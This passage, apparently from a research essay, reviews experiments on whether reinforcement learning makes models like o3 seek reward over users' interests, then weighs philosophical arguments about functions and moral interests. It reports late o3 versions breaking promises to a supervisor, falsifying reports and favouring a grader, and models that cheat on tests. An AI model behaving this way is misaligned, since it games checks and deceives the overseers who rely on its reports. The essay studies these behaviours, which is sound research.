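A reward-seeker is hard to detect because it behaves just like a model that wants to help its users as long as the grader rewards helping them. The researchers therefore changed what models believed by training two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, while users preferred ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed both preferences.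 If the first copy then writes more comprehensions than the second, the model is following the grader's preferences over the users'.

Giving the two parties opposite preferences is essential because, in early trials, models that learned one party's preference often assumed that the others shared it. The researchers also checked the method on three models they had trained, one each to please users, the grader and OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in nearly every comparison, although the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

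They then studied four versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. For each version they trained 36 copies, covering three coding style choices and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against each of the other parties. Pairings without the grader changed comparatively little, which suggests that the later versions had not simply become more responsive to authority in general. The rise was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, but smaller and mixed on the other two.

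Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using it. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other set, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

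| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, or from about 0.75 to 4.2 on the log-odds scale. That scale, which the researchers used for coding style, accounts for how little room a rate near 0 or 100 per cent has to move. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model could succeed only by falsifying a report. The levels are less informative than the gaps because both sets of documents made the early version break its promise much less often than before, perhaps because so much text about honesty made the topic more salient.

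Models that had learned to cheat on tests also became more sensitive to the grader. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

The effect doesn't seem to be universal. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a failed attempt to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. We don't know which differences between the two models or their training explain the different results.

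These experiments show that late versions of o3 respond to beliefs about the grader. They do not establish that responding to the grader is a *function* of something inside the model, because the tendency might have grown as a by-product of better reasoning. Højmark and colleagues describe a result from Anthropic that bears more directly on this. Using probes, researchers found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 represents environments that are easy to cheat in differently from those that are not, and that this distinction grows during training. When they pushed the model's activations away from its representation of the grader, its training reward fell. If representing the grader earned reward while the model was learning, that could explain why training kept the representation.

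### Why such a trait would spread

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, examines why some traits of a model become more common during reinforcement learning. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures responsible, and tests it on several models and training methods. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

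*Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis from a simple mathematical model. Suppose a trick raises the reward by 1 in a single environment, while reward-seeking, here checking what the grader wants, raises it by 0.5 in every environment. If training uses only the environment where the trick works, the trick does better. If training is spread evenly over 100 environments, the trick gains only 0.01 on average, while checking still gains 0.5. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before it beats the trick. In the toy model, the boundary between these outcomes is roughly a straight line when the initial rarity of reward-seeking and the variety of training are both plotted on logarithmic scales.

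If a general tendency to track the grader spreads because it helps a network find out what earns reward, then its function on the selected-effects view is to find that out, not to cheat on any particular test. The view therefore predicts that removing one faulty test would leave the tendency in place.

### What a loss reveals about a network's aims

A network trained to lower a loss need not aim at a low loss. Natural selection favours inclusive fitness, yet hearts don't represent fitness and few people care about their own. Højmark and colleagues similarly argue that a model can reliably earn reward without having a concept of it. The loss helps explain why a component persisted, but what the component responds to and what the whole system pursues depend on how the component came to lower the loss.

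The loss also can't distinguish between motives that led to the same behaviour throughout training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the assumptions that make reward-seeking plausible also support several related motives. For instance, a model might aim to be the version that its developers keep. During training, this aim would usually lead to the same actions as seeking reward, but it could lead to different ones after training.

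Reinforcement learning also does not always produce a reward-seeker. At OpenAI, reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios that targeted beneficial traits improved behaviour on dozens of benchmarks, including some outside the training domains, and the gains held up under adversarial pressure. A skilled reward-seeker would also behave well on benchmarks, so this is weaker evidence about motives than an experiment that changes beliefs about the grader. Still, the Olmo result is another reason not to infer a motive from the training method alone.

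If one strategy receives more reward than another and the model tries both often enough, we should expect the more rewarded strategy to become more common, whatever the developers intended. If part of a network never affected the loss, lowering the loss is not its function. To learn more about a network's aims, researchers have to examine its training history or test it in situations where the candidate aims would lead to different actions.

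### Whether functions ground interests

Drought seems bad for an oak tree, although the tree presumably feels nothing. Some environmental philosophers conclude that living things have a good of their own, which gives people a reason to consider them for their own sake. In 2013, John Basl and Ronald Sandler argued that drought is bad for the oak because of the tree's selected-effect functions. The function of its roots is to take up water, which they can't do in a drought.

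Basl and Sandler then argued that the same reasoning applies to artefacts. If a history of selection is enough to give an oak a good of its own, there seems to be no principled reason to require that the selection be natural. An artefact whose parts have functions through selection would have a good too, and so would a trained network. They accepted this consequence, but said that having a good only makes something a candidate for moral consideration. Basl later argued in *The Death of the Ethic of Life* (2019) that if simple artefacts have the same kind of good and plainly do not matter morally, then such a good is not enough to make oaks matter either.

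One reply is that an artefact's good belongs to its makers. The philosopher Paul Taylor argued in the 1980s that people build their own purposes into machines, whereas an organism's ends are its own. On this view, rust on a car is bad only for the driver. But the argument works only if a machine's functions consist in people's intentions. If people merely caused the selection, as when they write a loss function to train a network, the resulting functions no more belong to them than the functions of a greyhound's legs belong to its breeder. Gary Varner, who based organisms' interests on selected functions, excluded artefacts by counting only natural selection. Justifying that restriction requires explaining why natural selection should matter morally when selection by people does not.

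A more promising reply is based on what the functions do for the thing that has them. An oak's roots, leaves and bark keep the oak alive, whereas a network's components do nothing to keep the network in existence. This difference holds regardless of who did the selecting, and it would exclude networks but not trees. The reply would have to be reconsidered for a system that maintained its own hardware.

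Even among animals, selected functions can also be a poor guide to what is good for the individual that has them. Male antechinuses, small Australian marsupials, mate so intensely during a single short season that the accompanying stress hormones kill them. Selection favoured the behaviour because it produced offspring, but it is hard to believe that dying this way is good for the male. The argument from functions would imply that getting fake solutions past tests is good for the model with the faulty grader, and that developers who train this out of it are setting back its interests. They may be changing what its parts are for, but it's far from obvious that they have harmed anything.

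Many philosophers would say that only beings with experiences have interests that matter morally. On that view, the oak or the network has such interests only if it can feel, and a history of selection does not show that it can.
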